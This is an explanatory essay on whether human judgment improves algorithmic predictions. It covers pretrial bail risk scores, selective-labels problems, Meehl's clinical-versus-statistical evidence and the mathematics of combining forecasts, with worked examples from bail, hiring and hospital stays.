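# Whether Independent Human Judgment Adds Value When Algorithms Predict Better

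## The question and the terms it turns on

Judges, doctors, social workers and loan officers make decisions that depend on predictions: whether a defendant will return for trial, whether a patient will get worse overnight, whether a borrower will repay. Algorithms can now make many of these predictions. An algorithm here means any fixed rule that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction, whether it is a nine-item checklist or a language model. A risk score is an algorithm's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites studies, going back to Paul Meehl's in 1954, which found that such rules predict better than people do. If the algorithm predicts better, does a person's own judgment, formed before seeing the algorithm's answer, still add anything?

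In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge setting bail at a first hearing decides whether someone under arrest can go home on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or has to deposit cash. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the information the judge receives. A police officer gives a sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes adds how long the arrestee has lived in the area and whether he has a job and family there. In some hearings the judge also gets a printout of the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which uses age and criminal history to produce scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A second formula converts these into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore.

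In a hypothetical case, a judge is setting bail for a man charged with theft. The judge reads the officer's account, hears that the man has worked at the same warehouse for four years, and decides on a signature bond. The judge then looks at the algorithm's printout, which shows a risk score of 5 out of 6 for missing court and a recommendation of cash bail.

Disagreements like this are common. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decision with the PSA's recommendation in 943 Dane County hearings where the judge never saw the PSA. The two differed in 30 percent of cases. In 195 of the 284 disagreements, the PSA was harsher, recommending cash bail where the judge chose a signature bond. In another 948 hearings the judge was given the PSA, and disagreement fell to about 24 percent.

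### Predicting and deciding

The printout contains scores, which are predictions that can be checked against what happens, and a recommendation about what to do. Data alone cannot produce a recommendation without some view of which mistakes are worse. Whether a 35 percent chance of missing court is too high for release depends on that view. For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, treat the choice of cutoff as a normative matter. Two judges can agree on a man's exact risk and still disagree about his bail because one minds jailing harmless people more than the other does.

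Kentucky is an unusually clear case of a recommendation changing judges' decisions while the predictions stayed the same. From March 2011 its judges learned whether a defendant counted as low, moderate or high risk. About 90 percent of cases fell into the lower two groups, yet judges released only 32 percent of those defendants without money bail. In June the legislature passed a law recommending no money bail for both groups. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just either side of the line between moderate and high risk, and found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 50 percent for those just below it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports Albright's interpretation that a judge who followed the law and got a bad result could now share the blame with the legislature. A change in judges' behaviour after a risk tool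 is introduced therefore doesn't by itself show that they learned anything about risk.

### Three arrangements, and what "human first" means

Ben-Michael and colleagues compare three ways of running such a system. In the human-alone system, the judge decides without a score. In the algorithm-alone system, the score and a fixed cutoff determine the decision. In the human-with-algorithm system, which Imai and colleagues call by far the most popular, the judge sees the algorithm's output and makes the final decision. The performance of one system is a poor guide to the performance of another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool can beat judges when each works separately and still not improve judges' decisions if they disregard its advice.

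It also matters when the person sees the score. In a human-first workflow, the person records a judgment, preferably with a number or degree of confidence, before seeing the algorithm's answer. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a judge already agreed with the score or moved towards it after seeing it. The workflow then needs a rule for disagreement, and the rules in use differ a good deal. The theft case can illustrate the differences if the judge writes down a 20 percent chance that the man misses court, the algorithm estimates 40 percent, and the court asks for cash above 35 percent.

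One rule is to let the judge revise. Psychologists call this set-up the judge-advisor system, where "judge" means whoever decides. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version. Participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted and rated again. The difference between the first and final answers shows how far the advice moved them. Our judge might raise the estimate to 25 percent and keep the signature bond, or raise it to 38 percent and ask for cash.

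Another rule is to average the two estimates. The average of twenty and forty is thirty, which is under the cutoff, so the man goes home regardless of what either side would have preferred. This is a mechanical combination, in which a fixed formula merges the two judgments and neither side makes the final decision. The weights needn't be equal, but both sides have to supply numbers.

The remaining rule sends disagreements to a second reviewer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call their version the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The rule works with plain yes-or-no answers, and at least one person reaches each decision independently. It also requires the second person's time. Across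 the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person.

### Two kinds of error, and AUC

To test whether any of this improves prediction, we need a way to score predictions. The table below shows invented data for eight defendants, all of whom were released, so the outcomes are known.

| Defendant | Risk score | What happened | Cash bail above 45% | Cash bail above 20% |
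|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | missed court | correct | correct |
| B | 55% | appeared | false positive | false positive |
| C | 50% | missed court | correct | correct |
| D | 40% | appeared | correct | false positive |
| E | 30% | appeared | correct | false positive |
| F | 25% | missed court | false negative | correct |
| G | 15% | appeared | correct | correct |
| H | 10% | appeared | correct | correct |

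A false positive is someone the rule marks as a risk who would have come to court. A false negative is someone the rule marks as safe who then doesn't come. Lowering the cutoff from 45 to 20 percent correctly marks F as a risk, but it also imposes cash bail on D and E, who would have come anyway. Which column is better depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

Counting correct predictions is a poor way to judge performance, particularly for rare events. Of the 1,891 arrestees whom Imai and colleagues followed, 109 went on to new violent criminal activity, so a rule that predicted "no violence" for everyone would have been useless despite being right 94 percent of the time.

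The usual remedy is the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that a predictor ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. In the table, three people missed court and five appeared, which makes fifteen pairs. A ranks above all five who appeared, C above four, and F above two. The ranking is therefore correct in eleven of the fifteen pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.73 whichever cutoff the court picks. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six real pretrial instruments that found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

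AUC measures only how well the scores rank cases. Halving every score in the table would leave AUC at 0.73 but make the percentages badly wrong. Calibration, a separate property, means that cases scored at 40 percent go wrong about 40 percent of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report it.

### Outcomes nobody sees

The table's third column is complete because all eight defendants were released, but court records have many gaps because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. McKay describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, White couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can know whether he would have come to court if released, so if the bail decision was a false positive,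 no record will ever show it. A false negative is visible because the defendant misses court. McKay notes that this imbalance may push decision-makers towards harshness.

Comparing judges' decisions directly with algorithmic scores is unreliable because researchers see outcomes only for cases decided one way, and the judges being evaluated made those decisions. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

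In another invented example, a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains 30. Of the 70, 14 miss court, a failure rate of 20 percent. A researcher asks what would have happened if the court had instead released the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores.

| | Among the 70 lowest scores | Among the 30 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 55 people, 8 missed court | 15 people, 6 missed court |
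| Judge detained | 15 people, outcome unknown | 15 people, outcome unknown |

The data can't show whether the score beats the judge, because releasing by score would also free 15 people whom the judge locked up, and how many of them would have failed is unknown. The naive comparison leaves them out. It counts 8 failures among the 55 low scorers with recorded outcomes, a rate of 14.5 percent against the judge's 20 percent. With the 15 included, the rate would be 8 out of 70, or 11 percent, if none of them had failed, and 23 out of 70, or 33 percent, if all of them had. The two methods would tie if six of the 15 had failed.

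If we assume that the fifteen would have behaved like released people with similar records, there are about two more failures and the score clearly does better. Whether that assumption is fair depends on why the judge detained them. The judge may have had private information, meaning facts about the case that a person can see and the algorithm can't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. If such facts led to the detentions, the fifteen are riskier than their records suggest. Or the judge may have been tired or disliked someone's manner, in which case the detentions reflect noise and the estimate is about right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point formally: a judge who sees more than the recorded facts makes the problem of missing outcomes worse.

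Missing outcomes distort the algorithm as well as its evaluation. A model that learns from past cases ought to estimate P(Y=1 | X), the chance of the bad outcome Y given the recorded facts X. But as *Learning under selective labels* explains, it can estimate only P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the same chance among people whom a judge chose to release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that a judge often only sets a bail amount, so whether the defendant can raise the money determines who stays in jail and whose outcome is missing.

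The problem can be partly solved because it is one-sided. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student working for a company that made very small loans. He could check the algorithm where it was stricter than the loan officer, because the officer had made the loan and the repayment was on file. Where the algorithm was more generous, there was no loan and so no outcome to check. In the bail example, only the lower-left cell leaves the comparison uncertain, since the judge and the score treat the people in the lower-right cell alike. If every mistake counts equally, releasing by score makes between 12 fewer and 18 more mistakes than the judge.

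An experiment in Dane County got around part of this problem. Staff computed the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit, so the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would appear if released. If the judge releases more people who then appear when given the printout, the judge must be imposing cash bail on fewer people who would have appeared. This makes it possible to measure the difference in false positives between the groups, though not the number in each. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this works as long as the arrestee doesn't know whether the judge had the score. For the algorithm alone, which never released anyone, their method yields only a range.

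### What "adds value" can mean

People who argue about human judgment often mean different things by its value. The narrowest meaning is that using a person's view makes the forecast more accurate. It isn't enough for the algorithm's score to improve the person's predictions, because a person who does better with the score may still do worse than the score alone. Synergy means that the combination does better than either the person or the score alone.

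A person might also bring decisions closer to the right values without predicting better. The judge in the theft case could accept the 40 percent estimate and still decide against cash bail because it would make the man lose his job over a minor charge. If the man then misses court, a tally of errors would include the decision, though the judge may have weighed omitted payoffs, the legitimate aims that the algorithm's target outcome leaves out.

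The model itself can also fail. For example, the man's file may contain somebody else's conviction. A person who predicts worse than the formula on ordinary cases could still add value by catching the few where it has gone badly wrong, but only if they can tell those cases from the rest. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes the ideal overseer as someone who follows accurate outputs and overrides inaccurate or biased ones. We can't tell from a count of overrides whether anyone comes close to that.

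Finally, a human decision-maker answers for the outcome. Berger and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping people involved, since the law can hold an expert accountable but not an algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight* is less sure that oversight provides this accountability, and argues that a human in the loop can shield the agencies and vendors who chose the system. In Albright's reading, Kentucky's judges became more lenient because a recommendation took some of the blame off them. Accountability can also conflict with accuracy, since averaging two predictions may give the most accurate result but leave nobody who made the decision.

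There are three competing views about what to do when an algorithm predicts better than people. The first is that the algorithm should decide, because people's case-by-case corrections will mostly add error. The second is that the two should be combined, because people and algorithms make mistakes on different cases and each can offset some of the other's. The third is that a person should keep the decision, because it involves more than the predicted outcome and somebody has to weigh the other considerations and answer for the result.

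## The case for letting the algorithm decide

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the classic case for this view in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He had found about 20 studies that compared professionals with formulas, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well. Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, answered 17 objections and reached the same conclusion more bluntly. They wrote that clinical experience is "only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence" when the person telling the anecdotes has a professional licence.

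Suppose an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school, and the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that he will do poorly. The school can't both admit and reject him, so it doesn't help to say that good practice uses both methods. Someone has to find out which method is right more often. This argument is weaker against averaging the two predictions, which lets the school use both without choosing between them. But the school would still have to show that the average is more accurate than the algorithm's prediction alone.

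### Collecting facts and combining them

Meehl distinguished the kind of facts behind a prediction from the method of combining them, two things people tend to confuse. The facts can be test scores or impressions from an interview, and either a person or a formula can combine them. A psychologist who forms an opinion from a personality-test profile is combining numbers informally. A parole board that looks up a prisoner's life history in a statistical table is combining non-numerical facts formally. Meehl's claim is only about the method of combining facts, so he and Grove accept formulas that include a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient seemed "withdrawn".

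They give a striking example from 1941, when a researcher named Wittman published a scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It had 30 items, which ranged from how long the psychosis had lasted to whether the patient's character was more "anal" or "oral", so much of it consisted of the impressions psychiatrists ordinarily form. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, using earlier studies as a guide. The hospital's psychiatrists also made their own prognosis at a conference before treatment began. This is how often each was right, grouped by how the patients turned out:

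| Outcome | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slight improvement | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Moderate improvement | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Great improvement | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Over all 343 patients, the scale's predictions were right about 81 percent of the time and the psychiatrists' about 45 percent. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes, and Grove and Meehl think this probably inflated the psychiatrists' figures.

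On this view, the judge in the theft case can still contribute by supplying facts, such as that the man has worked at the same warehouse for four years. The court could record time in current job for every defendant, measure how well it predicts appearance, and add it to the formula with whatever weight the data support. The judge shouldn't halve the algorithm's estimate because a steady job sounds reassuring.

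### Counting the comparisons

The comparisons began well before Meehl's book. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. For each man, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists with access to the same factors also made predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

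Sarbin's 1943 study gave the professionals a larger advantage in information. He compared college counsellors with an equation that used two numbers, an aptitude score and the student's high school record, to predict first-year grades. The counsellors had both numbers, as well as other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

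The meta-analysis that Grove and Meehl report pools studies published in English since the 1920s. Each study had to report how accurately both a person and a formula predicted something about the health or behaviour of the same individuals. Grove excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula could not, because the clinicians might have skipped the hardest cases. He also excluded studies where each side had information that the other lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the clinician had all the information the formula used and more. The formula never had more information than the clinician.

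This left 136 studies and 617 comparisons, on topics such as types of jaundice, bankruptcies and football results. Grove used the median gap within each study and counted anything smaller than 0.1 on his scale as a draw. A gap of 0.1 is roughly the difference between being right 50 and 60 percent of the time.

The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinician was more accurate in 8, and the two tied in 64. Grove had hoped to identify areas where clinicians do better, but the eight studies had no obvious features in common. He and Meehl attribute those eight results to sampling error and to the clinicians having more information than the formula. Clinicians' experience and years of training made little or no difference. When Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000, they estimated that the formula was about 10 percent more accurate on average. Meehl wrote in the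 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that the newer studies had "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way".

Later reviews looked at narrower areas. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) gathered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, spanning 56 years. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall and 13 percent more accurate in the most rigorous subset. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and how much information the practitioners and the formulas each had.

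The gap seems to be larger in hiring and university admissions. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies, matching the information available to formulas and human judges as closely as they could. They left out formulas whose inputs researchers had chosen after checking which ones correlated with the outcome, since those would look better than they were, and adjusted for the tendency of fitted formulas to do worse on new people. The formulas' predictions had a correlation with later job performance more than 50 percent higher than that of holistic judgments, even when the judges were experts who knew the jobs and organisations. If a hiring committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.30 with performance, a gain of that size would put the formula above 0.45.

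### Why formulas win

Meehl worked on the explanation with the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust. Part of the explanation is that people, unlike formulas, don't always give the same answer when they get the same facts. A parole officer may treat an old conviction as serious in one file and overlook it in the next. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about this kind of inconsistency. Noise is variation in judgments of similar cases that has nothing to do with the outcome, and it makes predictions worse even when the person's general approach is sound.

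People also give facts the wrong weights. Grove and Meehl compare this to estimating a supermarket bill by looking at the pile of groceries when the clerk could add it up. But the exact weights may matter less than consistency. They cite work, some of it by Dawes, in which equations with equal or even randomly chosen weights did remarkably well. In their own data, formulas with fitted weights did better than simple sums, though they expect the benefit of the best weights to be small in general.

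Poor feedback is another reason people predict less well than algorithms. A clinician who never finds out what happened to a patient can't learn which signs were misleading, and bail judges have the same problem with the defendants they detain. Better feedback might close some of the gap, but the evidence is mixed. In a 1965 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had participants make 861 diagnostic judgments and told them immediately after each one whether they were right. They still did much worse than an equation that added four test scores with equal weights. Grove and Meehl also point out that anything clinicians learn from their mistakes could be added to the formula, which would then apply it every time.

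They add that clinicians often build a theory of the person and reason forward from it, which requires them to make assumptions about events nobody can foresee, such as a job loss or a new relationship. A formula fitted to past cases doesn't need these assumptions because past outcomes already include the average effect of such events, and this keeps its predictions suitably cautious.

### Replacing judges with a model of themselves

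If inconsistency causes much of the error in human judgment, removing it should make a person's judgments more accurate even if nothing else changes. Goldberg tested this in 1970. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the test scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he checked both against those diagnoses, each of the 29 equations was more accurate than the clinician it was modelled on.

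A formula from psychology called the lens model equation shows how this can happen:

r = G × Rs × Re + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

Here r is the correlation between a person's predictions and what happens. Re measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from the recorded facts. Rs measures how consistently the person follows their own usual weights, and G measures how closely those weights match those of the best formula. C measures whether the person's departures from their usual weights capture something the best formula misses.

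Suppose that Re is 0.6, G and Rs are both 0.8, and C is 0.1. The first part of the equation gives 0.384 and the second 0.048, so the person's predictions correlate with the outcome at about 0.43. A model of the person is perfectly consistent, so its Rs is 1 and its correlation is G × Re, or 0.48. It loses the small insight in the person's departures from the model but gains more from consistency. The person would beat the model only if C were above 0.2. The best formula fitted to outcomes would reach 0.6.

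According to Kuncel and colleagues, earlier research found that C is usually zero or very small. The typical gain from replacing judges with models of themselves is also modest. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies with 52 prediction tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges or groups. The models did better than the judges in 42 tasks and raised the correlation with the outcome by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.14 in psychology, 0.11 in education, 0.02 in business and zero in medicine. It was 0.12 for novices (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.20) and 0.03 for experts (−0.07 to 0.10), so models of experts may do no better than the experts.

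Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the gain depends on expertise or field, because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Their estimate of the overall gain rose to 0.23 after they corrected for measurement error and similar distortions, which they could do for only some of the studies. These results are a weaker test of the case for algorithms than the earlier comparisons, because a model of a judge copies the judge's mistaken weights, while a formula fitted to outcomes doesn't.

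### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives a certain professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema this Friday. If the sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, nobody would stick with 84 percent. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many such rare facts, and together they could affect a good number of cases.

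Grove and Meehl agree that the sociologist should override the equation, but they deny that this gives parole boards and admissions committees a general licence to do the same. With yes-or-no predictions, any difference in accuracy between the person and the formula must come from the cases where they disagree. If people were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they aren't. Grove and Meehl conclude that people see exceptions like the broken leg too often. We remember when our hunch would have corrected the formula and forget when it would have made a correct prediction wrong.

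They add that the hip cast is an unusual kind of fact because anyone can see it and everybody knows that a person in one doesn't go out. A parole board that overrides a score because a prisoner seems to have turned his life around can't be sure that he has, or how much it would matter if he had.

This reasoning holds for disagreements as a whole, but Grove and Meehl acknowledge that it doesn't settle what happens in genuine broken-leg cases. Clinicians can disagree with a formula because they have noticed something special about a case, or because they weigh the ordinary facts differently and inconsistently. The table below uses invented numbers for 300 disagreements.

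| Reason for disagreement | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician noticed a special fact | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Clinician weighed the usual facts differently | 260 | 100 | 160 |
| Total | 300 | 130 | 170 |

The clinician does worse overall even though the deliberate overrides are right three times out of four. Following the formula except in those 40 cases would be the best policy, with 190 correct answers. A clinic that discouraged deliberate overrides but let clinicians decide the other cases would get 110, fewer than before. Grove and Meehl suggested that if research finds this pattern, clinicians should learn to override a formula occasionally, and only when the special fact is very clear. They called this an important question and knew of no study that had addressed it.

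In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers and had started using a job test, which managers could overrule. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations made worse hires, measured by how long the workers stayed. If managers had mostly been acting on useful private information, their exceptions should have improved the results. But the study compares managers who make many exceptions with those who make few, so it doesn't rule out that a few exceptions, based on clear information the test lacked, were justified.

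### Weak points

The 136 studies compare a human alone with an algorithm alone. They show which is better if we have to choose one, but they don't test whether the person's judgment could improve the algorithm's predictions. A person who predicts less accurately than an algorithm can still have information that the algorithm lacks.

The evidence on overrides is also weaker than Grove and Meehl suggest. They argue that people's departures from the formula must usually be wrong because people do worse overall. But in 64 of the 136 studies, people and formulas did about equally well, which means that where their yes-or-no predictions differed, each was right about half the time. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should favor the formula because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk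 apply a formula. But Grove and Meehl also describe a commercial service for interpreting personality tests that cost about $30 a report, while a clinician paid $30 an hour could interpret a profile in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20.

Some studies also left people little chance to use private information. In most of the tasks that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected, the judge worked from a written profile and never met the person. The judge could beat a linear formula only by finding a subtler pattern in the same facts, so a low value of C in these studies isn't evidence of what a bail judge might learn in a courtroom. The case for the algorithm is stronger where clinicians had extra information and still didn't predict better than the formula, as with Sarbin's counsellors. Even there, it isn't clear whether the extra facts were useless or the counsellors used them badly. If the counsellors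 used them badly, adding those facts to the formula could still improve it.

Hiring and admissions also have a version of the selective labels problem, because researchers usually have performance data only for the people who got in. If a committee's ratings determined who got in, everyone admitted has a high rating, and ratings that barely vary can't show much correlation with later grades. The formula's scores may vary more among the same students and so have a better chance of looking useful. Kuncel and colleagues didn't have the data to correct for selection. They think this probably makes the formula's advantage look smaller than it is, but where the committee's ratings determined who got in, it could make the advantage look larger.

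The average advantage is also small enough to disappear when a formula is used in a new place. Grove and Meehl argue that if a formula was 20 percent more accurate than clinicians in several studies and became 10 percent less accurate in a new clinic, it would probably still beat the staff there. But the average advantage in Grove's data is about 10 percent, so a loss of that size would eliminate it. Grove and Meehl do recommend checking a formula against local results, and note that a trainee or clerk could keep the tally.

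Finally, the choice between a person and a formula can depend on which mistakes matter more, as the choice of a bail cutoff does. Burgess's psychiatrists were more accurate than his formula for the men who succeeded on parole and less accurate for those who failed. In medicine, the few direct comparisons have rarely found diagnostic rules superior to doctors' judgment. Typically, one method clears more patients but also misses more disease, probably because the two use different cutoffs.

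## Why a less accurate judge can still improve a prediction

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, thought that someone with two forecasts of the same event who mainly wants accuracy shouldn't discard the worse one, because it nearly always contains some useful information that the better one lacks. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using their past errors to set the weights, and found that the combined forecasts could have a lower average squared error than either original set. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, writes that most forecasters trace the subject to this paper and to Reid's work of the same period.

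The less accurate of two forecasts may use facts that the other leaves out, or it may use the same facts but assume a different relationship between them. Bates and Granger were less hopeful about the second case, where combining the forecasts doesn't necessarily beat using the better one alone. So a person with information the algorithm lacks, such as a nurse who notices something the monitors don't record, has a better chance of improving the prediction than someone who only interprets the same facts differently.

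### How the errors combine

Suppose an algorithm and a doctor each predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Both are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero. The error spread (the standard deviation of the errors, roughly the size of a typical miss) is s1 for the algorithm and s2 for the doctor. The error correlation, r, measures how much the two tend to be wrong on the same patients and in the same direction.

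If the hospital puts a weight w on the doctor's prediction and 1 − w on the algorithm's, the error of the result is the same mixture of their two errors. Its average square is

V(w) = (1 − w)² × s1² + w² × s2² + 2w(1 − w) × r × s1 × s2

Mixing shrinks the errors that belong to only one of the two, because it multiplies each predictor's squared error by the square of a fraction. The part with r in it adds back the errors they share. Setting the slope of V to zero gives the best weight on the doctor:

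w = (s1² − r × s1 × s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r × s1 × s2)

The denominator is the average squared gap between the two predictions, so it is positive unless they always agree. The fraction's sign therefore depends on the numerator, which is positive only when r is below s1/s2. A doctor can be much less accurate than the algorithm and still deserve some weight if enough of the doctor's errors differ from the algorithm's.

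If the algorithm's error spread is 1 day and the doctor's is 1.5 days, their squared errors are 1 and 2.25.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the doctor | Squared error with the best weight | Squared error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight cuts the squared error by about 18 percent, even though the doctor's own squared error is more than twice the algorithm's. Equal weights cut it by only about 4 percent, and they increase it once the correlation exceeds 0.25. At 0.67 the doctor's prediction adds nothing. Above that, the formula gives the doctor a negative weight, which means moving the hospital's prediction away from the doctor's.

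The doctor and the algorithm share some unavoidable errors. Both will predict too short a stay if the patient catches an infection on the ward that nobody could have foreseen. This kind of luck makes their errors more correlated, but it doesn't change the best weight because it cancels out of the formula. It does reduce the percentage gain from combining their predictions. If the figures above exclude luck, and luck adds 1 to each squared error, the algorithm's error rises to 2 and the best combination's to about 1.82, a gain of 9 percent instead of 18.

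### Showing the person the score first

Now suppose the hospital shows the doctor the algorithm's prediction before asking for the doctor's own. The doctor's error spread falls from 1.5 to 1.1 days, so the doctor's squared error nearly halves. But the doctor now tends to err in the same direction as the algorithm, and the error correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The best weight on the doctor drops to 0.04, which reduces squared error by less than 0.1 percent compared with the algorithm alone. Equal weights would make squared error about 5 percent higher than the algorithm's.

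A doctor who sees an algorithm's prediction before making a judgment may become more accurate by moving toward it. A hospital that measured only the doctor's accuracy would count this as a success. But the doctor is still less accurate than the algorithm, and the hospital has lost an independent judgment that, combined with the algorithm's prediction, would have been more accurate than either alone. This is the statistical argument for having doctors record their judgment before they see the prediction.

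The loss depends on how the doctor adjusts. If the doctor always moved exactly three quarters of the way towards the algorithm's figure, the doctor's answer would be close to the best combination, and the hospital could work out the doctor's original prediction. The loss occurs when the doctor moves a long way on some patients and hardly at all on others, for reasons unrelated to whether the doctor or the algorithm is right. In the example, the typical gap between the two predictions shrinks from 1.6 days to half a day, and the remaining gap is almost no help in identifying where the algorithm has gone wrong.

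The numbers in that example are invented, but Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value*, found a similar result with language models as the weaker forecasters. They asked four language models for probabilities on 4,974 yes-or-no questions with known answers. Each question already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model, but the language models did not see that forecast. The best language model's squared error was 25 percent higher than the existing forecast's. A weighted pool of the forecasts still had a squared error 3.35 percent lower than the existing forecast's (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 4.9).

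In a variant, Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast first. The models' own forecasts became more accurate, but their correlation with the existing forecast rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the potential gain from combining the two fell by 53 percent. People may react differently to seeing a forecast than the models did. The models also made their predictions after the events, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain from combining forecasts was similar but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

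The gain also depended on which crowd or market the language models' forecasts were combined with. It was about 7 percent for INFER, a forecasting crowd, and close to zero for Polymarket, a large prediction market. Within the markets and crowds, the best-fitting weight on the language models fell from 0.20 where participation was lowest to 0.03 where it was highest. Tiwari and colleagues think another forecast may add less to one that already draws on many people.

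### Choosing the weight

*Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) was an early test of combining a simple statistical model's forecasts with those of business managers. In all five situations studied, the combination was more accurate than either the model or the manager alone. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09 over the better of the two, an increase of 16 percent. These figures imply that the better forecast had an R² of about 0.56, so combining removed roughly a fifth of the remaining error.

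They also tested a rule of thumb that weights the model and the manager equally. Equal weights are optimal when the two are equally accurate, whatever their error correlation. If the managers had trailed their models in accuracy by as much as the doctor above trails the algorithm, averaging could easily have made the predictions worse. The managers evidently knew something that the models didn't capture, unlike the judges in most earlier research, where C in the lens model equation was near zero.

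The choice of weight could decide the theft case, where the judge's estimate is 20 percent, the algorithm's is 40 and the cutoff is 35. If the judge's estimate gets a weight of 0.26, the combined estimate is just under 35 percent and the man is released. If it gets a weight of 0.2, the combined estimate is 36 percent and he gets cash bail.

A court could estimate the weight by checking how much of the gap between judges and the score turned out to be justified in past disagreements. This method follows from the equations in Tiwari and colleagues' paper. If people whom judges rated 20 points below the score missed court 5 points less often than the score predicted, and other gaps follow the same pattern, the best weight on the judges is 5/20, or 0.25. The method needs past cases with known outcomes, and in bail cases these include only people whom judges released, a problem known as selective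 labels.

In forecasting, simple averages have often done well against weights estimated from correlations in the data, even though those weights should in theory be better. The economist Graham Elliott describes this as a long-standing puzzle. Bates and Granger had already noticed it, and it led them to consider weights other than the theoretically best ones. One shortcut is to ignore the correlation and weight each predictor by its accuracy alone. In the hospital example, this gives the doctor a weight of 0.31. It keeps nearly all of the 18 percent gain when the true correlation is 0.2, but makes the prediction worse than the algorithm's alone when the correlation is above about 0.48.

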